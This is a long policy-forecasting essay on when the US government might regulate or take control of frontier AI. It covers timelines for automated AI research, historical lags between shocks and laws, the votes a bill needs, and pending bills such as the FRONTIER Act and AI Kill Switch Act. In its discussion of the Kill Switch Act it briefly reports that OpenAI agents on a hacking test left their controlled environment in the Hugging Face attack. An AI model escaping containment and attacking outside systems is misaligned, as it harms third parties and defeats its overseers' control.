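Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission on November 2, as part of its plan to sell shares to the public. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that Anthropic warned investors in this version that it might be approaching the threshold, and treated the threshold as met in the version of November 10. Anthropic based the change partly on what it expected from its next models,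 so the later filing does not establish that research had already doubled in speed by then.

The filing matters for a forecast of government action because it is public. Officials might never have heard about faster research inside a company, but they can now read about it in a document for which the company is legally liable. But the agency that received it oversees what companies tell investors and has no say over which models they train. A doubling is also far short of the tenfold acceleration that Anderson-Samways and Delaney used in their workshop.

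### The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. The term means, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

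They arrive at the new date in several ways.

| Method | Date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's "research taste", its judgment about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 | Assumes that the recent, unusually fast rate will last |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI multiplies their work | Mid-2028 | Staff may exaggerate |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 | Uses one company's new index, and the curve's shape matters |
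| Extend the growth in AI's speed-up of research per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 | Depends on how much automation there was a year ago |
| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 | Assumes that better software alone can keep progress accelerating |
| Keep only those runs of the project's own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | Before METR's report, the model considered such an acceleration very unlikely |

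Forecasts of AI automation can depend heavily on the curve used to extend the data. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, on Anthropic's automation index, Claude "led" less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Leading means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. A straight line through the two points reaches 100% in February 2028. An S-shaped curve, which is common when a new technology spreads, passes 90% in February 2027. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked with full autonomy, and the last tasks to be automated may be the hardest, so neither date marks the arrival of a superhuman researcher.

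The six methods in the table share much of their evidence, so their agreement means less than it would if they were independent. Most of them use Anthropic's internal data or METR's interpretation of it, and Lifland and colleagues name the METR report as their biggest reason for changing their minds. If METR has overestimated AI's share of the acceleration, several of these dates will be too early.

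Lifland and colleagues take METR's figures to mean that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model, less than three months old, had put the chance of at least that much acceleration by November at under 4%. Evidence for something so unlikely should normally move a forecaster only part of the way toward believing it. If, for illustration, METR would report such an acceleration 80% of the time when it was real and 10% of the time when it wasn't, the report would raise the chance that it was real from 4% to 0.032 / (0.032 + 0.096) = 25%. Lifland and colleagues went much further than this, which makes sense only if they had stopped trusting the model that gave them the 4%. They say that the model was wrong, although they had not worked out why.

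Other specialists were surprised too. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong. Thezvi thinks the warnings from inside the companies should already have persuaded people. When specialists change their minds in the same week, it shows that they trust METR, but it doesn't add to METR's evidence.

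### What AI does with real tasks inside companies

Naam argues that charts built on benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do at work. In September and November 2026, OpenAI published data on how often its models completed real internal tasks of different lengths, and Google released a similar chart. AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools.

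By his calculation, the Epoch index implies an 80% horizon of roughly nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times too long, and roughly six hours for Google, which is 41 times too long. The original *AI 2027* scenario is off by a factor of more than 100.

Part of this gap arises because METR measures a task's length by the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and a specialist who already knows the code may be up to ten times faster. A fixed gap, even a large one, delays an exponential trend but doesn't stop it. If this difference in speed accounted for a full factor of ten at OpenAI, the remaining gap would be a factor of 3.3, which is only seven months of progress at a four-month doubling time.

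Naam's more damaging finding is that the gap is growing. From June to October, OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend. This may be because researchers who see a model improve start giving it harder and vaguer tasks, in which case its success rate would stay flat while its ability rose. Four or five months is also a short record for drawing either conclusion.

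Naam's data are also compatible with METR's central finding. METR was told that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, and an assistant that reliably works alone for only 16 minutes can still save a researcher hours every day. The superhuman researcher in the AI Futures forecast, by contrast, would have to work without people. Naam's figures are therefore weak evidence against a doubling in 2026 but much stronger evidence against full replacement of human researchers in 2027. However, the figures come from OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic has published nothing as detailed.

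### Why an expert panel says 2050

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median date of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so a median that allowed for the possibility that it never arrives would be later.

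Some of the gap between the 2027 and 2050 forecasts comes from different definitions. The panel's AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, including law, teaching and management. A superhuman AI researcher only has to surpass humans at AI research, where results are easier to check and companies have concentrated their efforts. Someone could consistently expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2028 and the panel's AGI a decade later.

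Differing definitions don't fully explain the gap between the forecasts. Lifland and colleagues also forecast AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is at least as demanding as the panel's AGI. They give it a 35–65% chance of arriving within the next fourteen months, before 2028. The panel's median for nearly the same event is more than two decades away.

The two groups had different evidence, because the panel answered before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's figures on real tasks and METR's report on Anthropic. The panel's members also come from a wider range of backgrounds, and many probably expect the messier parts of professional work to stay hard to automate for a long time. The AI Futures team expects automated research, once it exists, to overcome those difficulties quickly. The main question is whether an AI system that excels at research with checkable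 answers can use that skill to get good at everything else, and no benchmark or survey can test that yet.

Averaging 2027 and 2050 is a poor way to forecast. The panel's forecast is too old and too broad for predicting automated research, and the AI Futures date relies a lot on one heavily redacted report. Data from inside the companies are more direct evidence of when research will be automated than either forecast.

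### Dates for one trigger

The cyber incident that seems most likely to bring governments in is better forecast with a yearly probability than an arrival date. AI agents already have much of the necessary skill, and whether one of them interrupts a hospital or payment network in a given year depends more on safeguards and luck. Automated research does need an arrival date, with a trigger worded so that officials could act on it. The trigger here is that a leading developer publicly says it could do without its human researchers, and an outside evaluator with access to its data agrees. METR's work at Anthropic took about three months from the first day of access to publication, so the trigger comes about three months after the ability.

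The fast date uses the AI Futures Project's September 2027 estimate. The middle and slow dates use the ability to complete a month-long (167-hour) research task with 80% success as a proxy for the ability to replace researchers. From Naam's figure of 16 minutes in October 2026, the length of task a model can complete has to grow by a factor of 10,020 / 16 = 626, or 9.3 doublings.

| | Ability arrives | Trigger occurs | Assumptions |
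|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | September 2027 | December 2027 | METR is right about the acceleration and AI's share of it, no bottleneck appears, and skill at well-specified tasks carries over to real research |
| Middle | November 2029 | February 2030 | Performance on real tasks starts at OpenAI's adjusted level and doubles every four months |
| Slow | March 2032 | June 2032 | Performance starts at the same level but doubles every seven months |

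The middle date is the best single guess because it starts from what AI does at work and still allows for rapid growth. Its weakest assumption is the doubling time, which comes from benchmarks and may be too short if AI continues to improve at real tasks as slowly as it did between June and October. The date is also too early if a month-long task is too easy a stand-in for a whole research career, and too late if automation starts to shorten the doubling time.

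Only the fast date falls before the shorter forecast's deadline of December 2028. The middle date falls before the longer forecast's deadline of December 2031, and the slow date falls after both. All three dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development. If Congress passed the 60-to-90-day waiting periods that Amodei has proposed, each new generation of models would add two or three months of delay, and the trigger would come later because a government had already acted.

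## How long governments take to act, and what US law-making allows before 2029

A shock in 2027 could lead to a law in 2028, in 2035 or never, so a forecaster has to predict the lag as well as the shock. When Congress has passed a law in response to a shock, it has usually taken ten to seventeen months. But it has passed no law after many shocks, and President Trump can veto any bill on frontier AI until January 2029.

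### What followed earlier shocks

| Shock | Federal response | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein's letter on the atomic bomb, August 2, 1939 | Army sets up the Manhattan Project, August 13, 1942 | 36 months |
| Hiroshima, August 6, 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, August 1, 1946 | 12 months |
| Sputnik, October 4, 1957 | Act creating NASA, July 29, 1958; NASA opens October 1 | 10 months; 12 to opening |
| West Germany withdraws thalidomide, late November 1961 | Drug safety law, October 10, 1962 | 10 months |
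| Scientists call for a pause in some recombinant DNA work, July 1974 | Research guidelines, June 23, 1976 | 23 months, and no law |
| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, March 24, 1989 | Oil Pollution Act, August 18, 1990 | 17 months |
| School shooting in Newtown, December 14, 2012 | Gun safety law, June 25, 2022 | 114 months |
| Equifax discloses its data breach, September 7, 2017 | No general data-security law | None in the next seven years |
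| Cambridge Analytica reports, March 17, 2018 | No general privacy law | None in the next seven years |
| Colonial Pipeline cyberattack, May 2021 | Law on reporting cyber incidents, March 15, 2022 | 10 months |

The Manhattan Project took three years to start but didn't need its own statute, because the wartime government could pay for it in secret. Most members of Congress learned of the bomb from the news of Hiroshima. Within a year, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which gave a civilian commission ownership of all fissile material. That transfer of ownership is the closest American precedent for stage 6. A secret state AI project could also begin years before any public law.

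Congress acted quickly on thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, because a senator already had a bill. The senator, Estes Kefauver, had been investigating drug makers since 1959, mainly over prices. In July 1962 the *Washington Post* reported that a federal reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept thalidomide off the American market. Congress passed a drug law less than three months later. Its best-known provision requires manufacturers to prove that a drug works, although the problem with thalidomide was its safety.

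Recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genetic material from different organisms, is the case most like frontier AI because the people doing the work warned of its dangers. The National Institutes of Health responded with safety guidelines that only the researchers it funded had to follow. In 1977 and 1978, Congress debated several bills to extend the guidelines to private companies but passed none. By then, many scientists had come to think the danger was smaller than they had feared.

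The Equifax breach exposed the personal data of about 147 million people, and Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Both incidents led to hearings and large settlements or fines. Congress also made a small change in response to Equifax. A banking law of May 2018 let people freeze their credit files for free, but it did not change companies' general duty to protect data. Someone forecasting "a federal law after Equifax" would have had to decide in advance whether this law counted.

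The lag also depends on which event it is counted from, and counting only from the last shock before a law makes governments look fast. After the Newtown shooting, a bipartisan proposal on background checks failed in the Senate with 54 of the 60 votes it needed. Congress did not pass a gun law until June 2022, a month after another school shooting, in Uvalde, Texas. The lag is nine and a half years from Newtown and one month from Uvalde.

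Leaving out the shocks that produced no law is a bigger mistake. If the Einstein letter is set aside, since nobody was asking Congress for a law, the table holds nine shocks. Five of them led to a law within two years, with a median lag of about ten months. For all nine, the median is 17 months, and four had no matching law after two years. It is therefore better to estimate two things separately:

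P(law within t months of a shock) = p × F(t)

Here p is the chance that the shock leads to a law, and F(t) is the share of such laws that pass within t months. In this sample, F(24) is nearly 1 for the laws that came quickly, so most of the uncertainty is in p. We can't estimate p from this sample, because famous shocks are disproportionately ones that led to a law, but it is probably well below five in nine.

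The five quick laws are poor guides to the next two years because a president signed every one of them, and none had to survive a veto.

### Why action comes in bursts

The political scientist John Kingdon explained such timing in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on 247 interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington. He described three largely independent streams of problems, policies and politics. Problems come to officials' attention through crises, statistics and complaints. Specialists develop policies, often years before there is demand for them. Politics changes with elections, the public mood and who holds office. A "policy window" opens when a problem or a political change gives advocates a chance to join the three streams, and it usually closes soon.

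The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that would let the government order a model shut down, shows that solutions can come before problems. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) linked the bill's release on July 23 to OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack a few days earlier. But the draft text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is time-stamped July 13, eight days before OpenAI published its account. That account therefore can't have prompted the drafting, though the attack may have helped win support for the bill.

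Kingdon's theory is better at explaining laws than at predicting them, because an observer can always decide whether the streams had joined after seeing whether the law passed. A forecaster can still use it as a checklist. In December 2026 the problem was familiar and several bills existed. In politics, the election had changed Congress, but the president still opposed binding rules.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines the shocks more closely. He defined a focusing event as sudden, relatively rare, harmful or a sign of greater harm to come, concentrated on a place or community, and known to officials and the public at almost the same time. He compared hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that a disaster does more to change policy when an organized group of experts and advocates is ready to use it. Seismologists and engineers formed such a group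 for earthquakes, but hurricanes largely lacked one.

The Hugging Face attack meets only part of his definition. It was sudden and unusual, but the victim was a company most voters had never heard of, and officials depended on the companies for the facts. But AI safety experts are well organized and already have bills prepared, so Congress would have less to draft from scratch after a disaster that fits the definition better.

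The details of his oil-spill case are also a useful precedent. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills since the 1970s, partly over whether a federal law should override stricter state ones. The *Exxon Valdez* spill ended the deadlock, and the states kept their stricter laws. The main House bill on frontier AI has run into the same dispute over state laws.

Public attention doesn't last, however. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in which people discover a problem with alarm and expect a quick solution, then learn what the solution would cost and gradually lose interest. Downs thought this was most likely when the problem hurt only a minority, powerful groups benefited from its cause, and it was no longer exciting. Institutions founded during the alarm often survive, so attention rarely falls all the way to its earlier level.

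AI seems to have gone through a cycle like this already. Alarm about AI in 2023 led to Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025 with little apparent political backlash. The testing office survived under a new name. The current wave of concern may last longer because data centers are visible and raise costs for people nearby, but people could still resent data centers after losing interest in frontier models.

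### How quickly governments have responded to AI

| Starting point | Response | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 30, 2022 | China's rules on generative AI take effect, August 15, 2023 | 8.5 months |
| ChatGPT, November 30, 2022 | Biden's order, October 30, 2023; its reporting duty begins late January 2024 | 11 months; 14 to the duty |
| Mythos announced, April 7, 2026 | Trump's order on voluntary testing, June 2, 2026 | 8 weeks |
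| OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack, July 21, 2026 | White House accord, September 29, 2026 | 10 weeks |
| Proposal for the EU AI Act, April 21, 2021 | Act enters into force, August 1, 2024; Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, August 2, 2026 | 39 months; 63 to enforcement |

Voluntary measures came within weeks and binding orders within about a year. Binding legislation took more than three years in the European Union, where both the Parliament and the national governments have to pass a proposal. Lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models only during the negotiations, so for frontier AI a fairer starting point is the release of ChatGPT, 19 months after the proposal. The Commission's enforcement powers took another 44 months.

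These starting points are partly guesswork. Counting from the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 instead, for example, would shorten the lag for Biden's order to seven and a half months. China may have acted quickly because its regulators could build on existing rules for other kinds of online content. Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI by December 2026, four years after ChatGPT's release.

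The US executive can act before 2029 on almost any trigger that occurs before December 2028, but Congress can do so only if the trigger comes early. Forecasters should use separate lags for executive measures (eight weeks) and statutes (several years), because an average of the two would describe neither.

### What the midterm elections changed

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House. The December 1 count by Lau and colleagues did not account for three House seats. Democratic chairs can schedule hearings and votes from January. Senator Maria Cantwell, who wants independent testing, is in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, which has jurisdiction over much of AI policy.

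The exit polls give a less certain mandate for controlling frontier AI than the headlines suggested. In the NBC poll, 56% of voters called the issue either crucial to their vote for Congress (23%) or a major factor (33%). Crowell & Moring, who cite the 56% figure, describe the issue as AI and data centers, but Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, describe it as data centers alone. They also report that 76% of voters would oppose a new data center in their community, and quote a campaigner who says the issue "really defined affordability" for people. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that a similar majority called AI data centers a major factor, though not the most crucial issue. People who vote against data centers because of their electricity bills may not want the government to have the power to halt training runs.

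Congress may therefore satisfy these voters with laws about electricity. Crowell & Moring reports that on November 9, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25, a majority of more than two-thirds, to advance a bipartisan permitting bill that includes protections for electricity customers near data centers. No frontier AI bill has had that much support.

Polls that ask about regulation itself do show broad support. The National Law Review cites an October survey in which 66% of registered voters wanted more AI regulation. According to 80,000 Hours, four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. This support puts pressure on a Republican senator only if some voters would change their vote over it, and the exit polls can't separate those voters from the ones who were angry about data centers.

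### The votes a bill needs

| Task | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill | 60 votes to end debate, so 4 of the 44 Republicans | A simple majority, so no Republicans |
| Override a veto | 67 votes, so 11 of the 44 Republicans (25%) | 290 votes, so 28 to 31 Republicans (16–18%) |

These figures assume that every Democrat votes for the bill and every member turns up. The House figure is a range because three seats are still undecided.

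The Senate is the harder chamber in both cases. Finding four Republicans looks feasible, since 80,000 Hours names Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn as leading the push to act. It would be much harder to find eleven who would defy their own party's president on an issue he calls a hoax. Democrats could abolish the filibuster with a simple majority, but that would achieve little while Trump could veto the bill.

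Congress has overturned only about 7% of presidents' regular vetoes since 1789, and one of the ten from Trump's first term. That override is encouraging for supporters of AI rules because it was over the annual defense bill, and the Senate voted 81 to 13 to override on January 1, 2021. But Trump had already lost the election by then. He has been preparing to use the veto again. After the midterms he posted a picture of a cap with the word "VETO", according to Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026), and said that Congress would "have to come to us". He added that he was open to good ideas.

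Trump could also sign a bill, or let it become law by not acting on it for ten days (excluding Sundays) while Congress is in session. The six companies in his accord have accepted that its four steps might become law. The National Law Review suggests that the poor result could lead the administration and congressional Republicans to reconsider their resistance. A narrow bill that turned the accord into law would let Trump claim credit, and it would reach stage 3 if it required companies to send their audits to the government. Trump's acceptance of a bill seems more likely than a veto override to produce a statute before 2029.

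Democrats also disagree among themselves. Their proposals range from technical standards to a federal charter for AI companies modeled on banking, and incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a select panel on AI that would take some of their jurisdiction, as Lau and colleagues report. With 259 House seats, the party can pass a bill there even if some of its members vote no, but in the Senate it needs another Republican vote for each Democrat who votes no.

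### Ways around a veto

Presidents find it hardest to veto bills that keep the government running, and 80,000 Hours recommends using these bills to fund CAISI, the federal testing office. The cyber reporting law that followed the Colonial Pipeline attack passed as part of a large spending bill. Even after a law is signed, though, its requirements may not take effect until later. Under the cyber law, companies did not have to report anything until an agency wrote the detailed rules, and in 2025 the agency postponed its final rule to 2026.

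The other obvious way to pass new AI duties is to add them to the annual defense bill, which Congress usually finishes in December. Lau and colleagues report that in late 2026 both parties' leaders in the House supported adding restrictions on chip exports to the bill, but chip controls don't count toward any of the six stages. After the present bill, only those of late 2027 and late 2028 fall inside the two-year window. The 2028 bill would come too late for most new duties to begin before the window closed, so in practice the 2027 bill is supporters' one good chance.

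A provision added to a must-pass bill still has to be negotiated. If Trump objects strongly enough, he can threaten to veto the whole bill, and negotiators usually drop a disputed provision rather than leave the armed forces without an authorization. The provisions most likely to survive are those he can tolerate, such as money for testing or a duty to report incidents.

Congress can hold hearings without the president's agreement. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to the National Law Review. From January those leaders can issue subpoenas, and a company that defies one risks prosecution for contempt. Subpoenas come close to binding disclosure, but they should not count as stage 3 because each demands particular documents from a particular company and creates no standing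 duty. Testimony under oath could still reveal the next trigger.

Senators can also hold up the president's nominees, though this affects who applies the rules more than what the rules are.

### The pending bills, by stage

Congress had several serious proposals before it at the end of 2026. Those introduced as bills will expire when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

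| Proposal | Status in late 2026 | Stage it would reach |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (House) | Introduced July 23, 2026; in committee | 3 and 4 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | Introduced July 23, 2026; in committee | 3, and 4 for models already in use |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (Senate) | Introduced September 29, 2025; in committee | 3 |
| Great American AI Act (House) | Draft of June 4, 2026, since split up | None without its safety provisions, which became the FRONTIER Act |
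| Cantwell's framework (Senate) | Principles | 3, and 4 if a failed audit blocks release |
| Blackburn's draft (Senate) | Discussion draft | None through its duty of care alone |

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the draft, if filed as a single bill, would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The sponsors divided it. Eleven bills carrying most of the draft cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules went to the Energy and Commerce Committee as the FRONTIER Act. Crowell & Moring date that bill to June, when the larger draft appeared, but LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that Obernolte introduced it on July 23.

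It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as Biden's order, and puts heavier duties on bigger companies. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the main duties. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo a yearly audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to retain a licensed outside verifier with access to unredacted records. Breaking these rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day.

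Under the text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), large developers would summarize the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models for a Commerce official, normally every three months. This obscure duty may be the most important one for forecasting. Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. With these reports, officials would be less likely to miss automated AI research.

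The bill's stage 4 power would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days. The secretary would need a written finding to issue a final order and a new finding to renew it. Companies could challenge an order at a hearing and in court. These limits make the power suitable for an emergency, but not for the long, deliberate slowdown that Amodei wants.

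The same section would also take some power away from the government, because it would be the only way for any federal body to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer improvise such a restriction, though export controls imposed for other reasons would presumably remain. A law that moved the United States to stage 4 could therefore make some kinds of intervention harder.

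The dispute over state laws may decide whether the bill passes. As introduced, the bill would stop states from adding their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic AI risks. Companies want one set of rules, and many Democrats fear that a weak federal law would replace stronger state ones. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan was rewriting the bill in November to override only weaker state laws and to add disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. They would please more Democrats, but Republican support matters more to the bill's passage.

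The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Secretary of Homeland Security powers over companies that offer their AI systems to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would need a way to shut their systems down and would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. After such an incident, the secretary could order a company to cut off users or shut the system down, and a company that ignored the order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The act would not let the secretary stop a training run.

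The act's wording fits the Hugging Face attack badly. It excludes incidents during "structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when the attack began. A lawyer could answer that the exclusion ended when the agents left the controlled environment. The act also covers technology that a company makes available to third parties, whereas OpenAI attributed the attack mainly to an internal research model. The sponsors would probably have to amend the act to cover this kind of event, even though such an event is what made it popular. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, has asked for a similar change to that bill. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports that he wanted a committee vote in September, but by the middle of that month Obernolte was still hoping for a first hearing in November.

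Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require developers to take part in an Energy Department testing program and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. Developers who don't comply would be barred from deploying a model, with a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill falls short of stage 4 because developers who take part could still release a model that did badly in the tests. The bipartisan bill would also have the department draw up options for dealing with superintelligence, including "potential nationalization" (stage 6), but this doesn't bring nationalization much closer.

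Cantwell's framework calls for enforceable standards, independent audits before release and compulsory incident reports. It is the least finished of the main proposals, but Cantwell will probably control the committee that any Senate bill has to pass through. Blackburn's draft would put a duty of care on AI developers, which would help injured people sue but would not by itself require anyone to report anything to the government.

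Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed. That would be stage 4 from the first day, but such a bill has little chance against this president. Kennedy tried a more modest measure in September, a kill switch that companies would control and that would have given the government no power over a model. Even so, he told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that an AI law was impossible before the midterms and probably also in the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

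Two proposals are called the SAFE AI Act. One is the draft bill that includes a power to block releases. The other is part of a July framework by Senator Mark Warner, and Crowell & Moring describe it as a testing process led by NIST. A forecaster who reads only that the SAFE AI Act has advanced therefore can't tell which stage is nearer.

### One president in the shorter window, two in the longer

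Every bill that passes Congress in the two-year window goes to Trump, because the next president takes office on January 20, 2029. Some measures would have to become law well before the December 2028 deadline to take effect by then. The FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to set up its incident-reporting system, so Trump would have to sign it by early July 2028 for companies to begin reporting through it that year. Registration of large developers starts a year after enactment, so he would have to sign the bill by the end of 2027 for registration to start before the deadline. The bill's emergency power doesn't have to wait for new rules, so it could take effect sooner, and stage 4 could again come before stage 3.

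Given past delays, a trigger would have to occur even earlier to be useful. If Congress takes ten months to pass a law and officials take six more to put it into effect, the trigger has to occur by August 2027 for the duties to begin by December 2028. If Congress takes seventeen months, as it did after the *Exxon Valdez*, the trigger has to occur by January 2027, the month the new Congress first meets. The Hugging Face attack was early enough, provided it is shocking enough. Congress would have to pass a law by December 2027 to act as quickly as it did after the *Exxon Valdez*.

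The five-year window is different because it includes almost three years of the next presidency and a new Congress elected at the same time. If the new president favored binding rules and Congress started work in January 2029, then with the same lags a law would pass between November 2029 and June 2030, and its duties would apply by the end of 2030, a year before the window closes. A new president could also act faster by issuing an order like Biden's. This reasoning doesn't hold if the winner shares Trump's view, so the chance for December 2031 depends heavily on an election whose result nobody can yet predict.

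A law made at the European pace would miss even the longer deadline. If Congress took up a comprehensive bill in January 2029 and the bill took 63 months to come into full force, enforcement would begin in April 2034.

In the fast case for automated AI research, an outside evaluator confirms in December 2027 that a leading developer could do without its human researchers. A ten-month lag would then end in October 2028, in the last weeks of a presidential campaign, and the duties would start in April 2029, after the shorter window has closed. In the middle case, the confirmation comes in February 2030. With a ten-month lag, the duties would start in June 2031, inside the longer window, but with a seventeen-month lag they would start in January 2032, a month too late.

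## What forecasters predicted, and how the predictions have fared

The estimate made by adding lags to trigger dates is one person's, and it is easier to trust if other forecasters have reached something similar by other means. Their published forecasts are an imperfect check, because most concern a slightly different event, several come from fewer than a dozen people, and none of those below dates from after the midterm elections. A few can already be checked against events. Forecasters were right that Congress would pass no AI statute by the end of 2025, but an earlier group thought a federal reporting requirement unlikely only months before President Biden ordered one.

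### How the IAPS workshop worked

The most careful forecast of state-led AI development comes from a workshop that Anderson-Samways and Delaney held for IAPS in 2025. They listed 82 possible participants and invited 26, of whom 11 took part. Six were professional forecasters, and the other five were experts on US AI policy with experience at organizations including the Defense Department, the CIA, an Energy Department laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two AI companies.

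The group met online for three hours and followed the IDEA protocol (the letters stand for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). IDEA is a variant of the Delphi method, in which people make a forecast, see each other's answers and reasons, and forecast again. Delphi pushes the group toward a consensus, whereas IDEA lets disagreements stand and averages the answers. The workshop had seven steps:

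1. A professional forecaster trained the participants to give well-calibrated probabilities, mainly for the benefit of the policy experts.
2. The organizers went through the definitions and the doubtful cases.
3. Each participant privately entered a probability, a 90% interval and reasons.
4. The organizers revealed everyone's answers under pseudonyms, and participants could revise their own.
5. Participants saw data on past technologies for the first time and could revise again.
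6. A facilitator from RAND led a discussion of the disagreements.
7. Participants gave their final answers.

On average, participants gave a 34% chance that a government-led project would build the first AI to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming that AI appeared in the United States by the end of 2035. The policy experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%.

That gap is weak evidence that the two professions see the question differently, because there were only five experts, and one of them answering 20% instead of 80% would have closed it. There is some reason to favor the forecasters, since people with strong forecasting records have beaten subject experts on questions up to a year ahead. There is much less evidence that they do so on questions that run for a decade.

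The average 90% interval ran from 11% to 61%. An interval around the probability of a single event is hard to interpret, since the event will either happen or not. The organizers therefore asked participants to imagine an ideal forecaster with all the information anyone could gather, and to give a 90% interval for that forecaster's answer. The wide average interval shows that participants thought better information could change their forecasts a lot.

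Participants also divided the 34% among five routes.

| Route | Chance | A reason for it | A reason against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium of two or more laboratories | 14% | The government would not want to pick a winner | The companies are rivals and may work badly together |
| One willing contractor | 9% | Companies want to build such a system anyway, and a contract brings money and some legal protection | Congress would have to pay for it |
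| Government laboratory | 4% | The government could ban private work on AGI and hire the staff | Government laboratories are far behind in talent and computing power |
| Nationalization partway through | 4% | A sudden disaster could call for quick action | Officials may not know what a training run will produce until it ends |
| Legal compulsion of one company | 3% | A military adversary might make a breakthrough | Companies need no compulsion to build what they already want to build |

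Nationalization and compulsion, the two routes that involve forcing a private company, make up only 7 of the 34 points. Two participants pointed out that the consortium was defined very broadly, which partly explains its share. Participants gave a 46% chance that the Defense Department or an intelligence agency would control a government-led project if one succeeded.

### Why past technologies suggested 59%

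The data in the fifth step covered 35 American innovations. Anderson-Samways and Delaney sorted them into five reference classes, meaning sets of past cases similar enough to supply a starting probability. The share of government-led projects varied enormously:

- 23% of historically significant AI models;
- 40% of general-purpose technologies, which spread through the whole economy;
- 57% of dual-use technologies, which can both help and harm;
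- 63% of ambitious projects in science and engineering;
- 78% of megaprojects, which cost more than 0.1% of US GDP.

People will therefore expect the state to lead advanced AI if they think of it as a megaproject, but not if they think of it as the next AI model. Advanced AI plausibly belongs to all five classes, so the organizers built a tool that combined them. The tool uses a linear regression to estimate how much each feature raises or lowers the chance that the government leads, then applies these effects to a technology with all the features. With equal weights, it gave a 59% chance of government leadership. This is higher than the 52% plain average of the five shares because a regression adds up separate effects instead of averaging the classes. Estimating five effects from 35 cases leaves a lot of uncertainty, and the tool's 90% interval ran from 21% to 88%.

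Eight of the eleven participants raised their forecasts because of these data, but the group's final forecast was still 25 points below the tool's. The participants' reasons explain most of the difference. Four expected the government to prefer a supporting role. Four thought the capability might arrive within several years, before a slow-moving government could organize a project. Three thought the government was more likely to acquire a finished system, which would not count.

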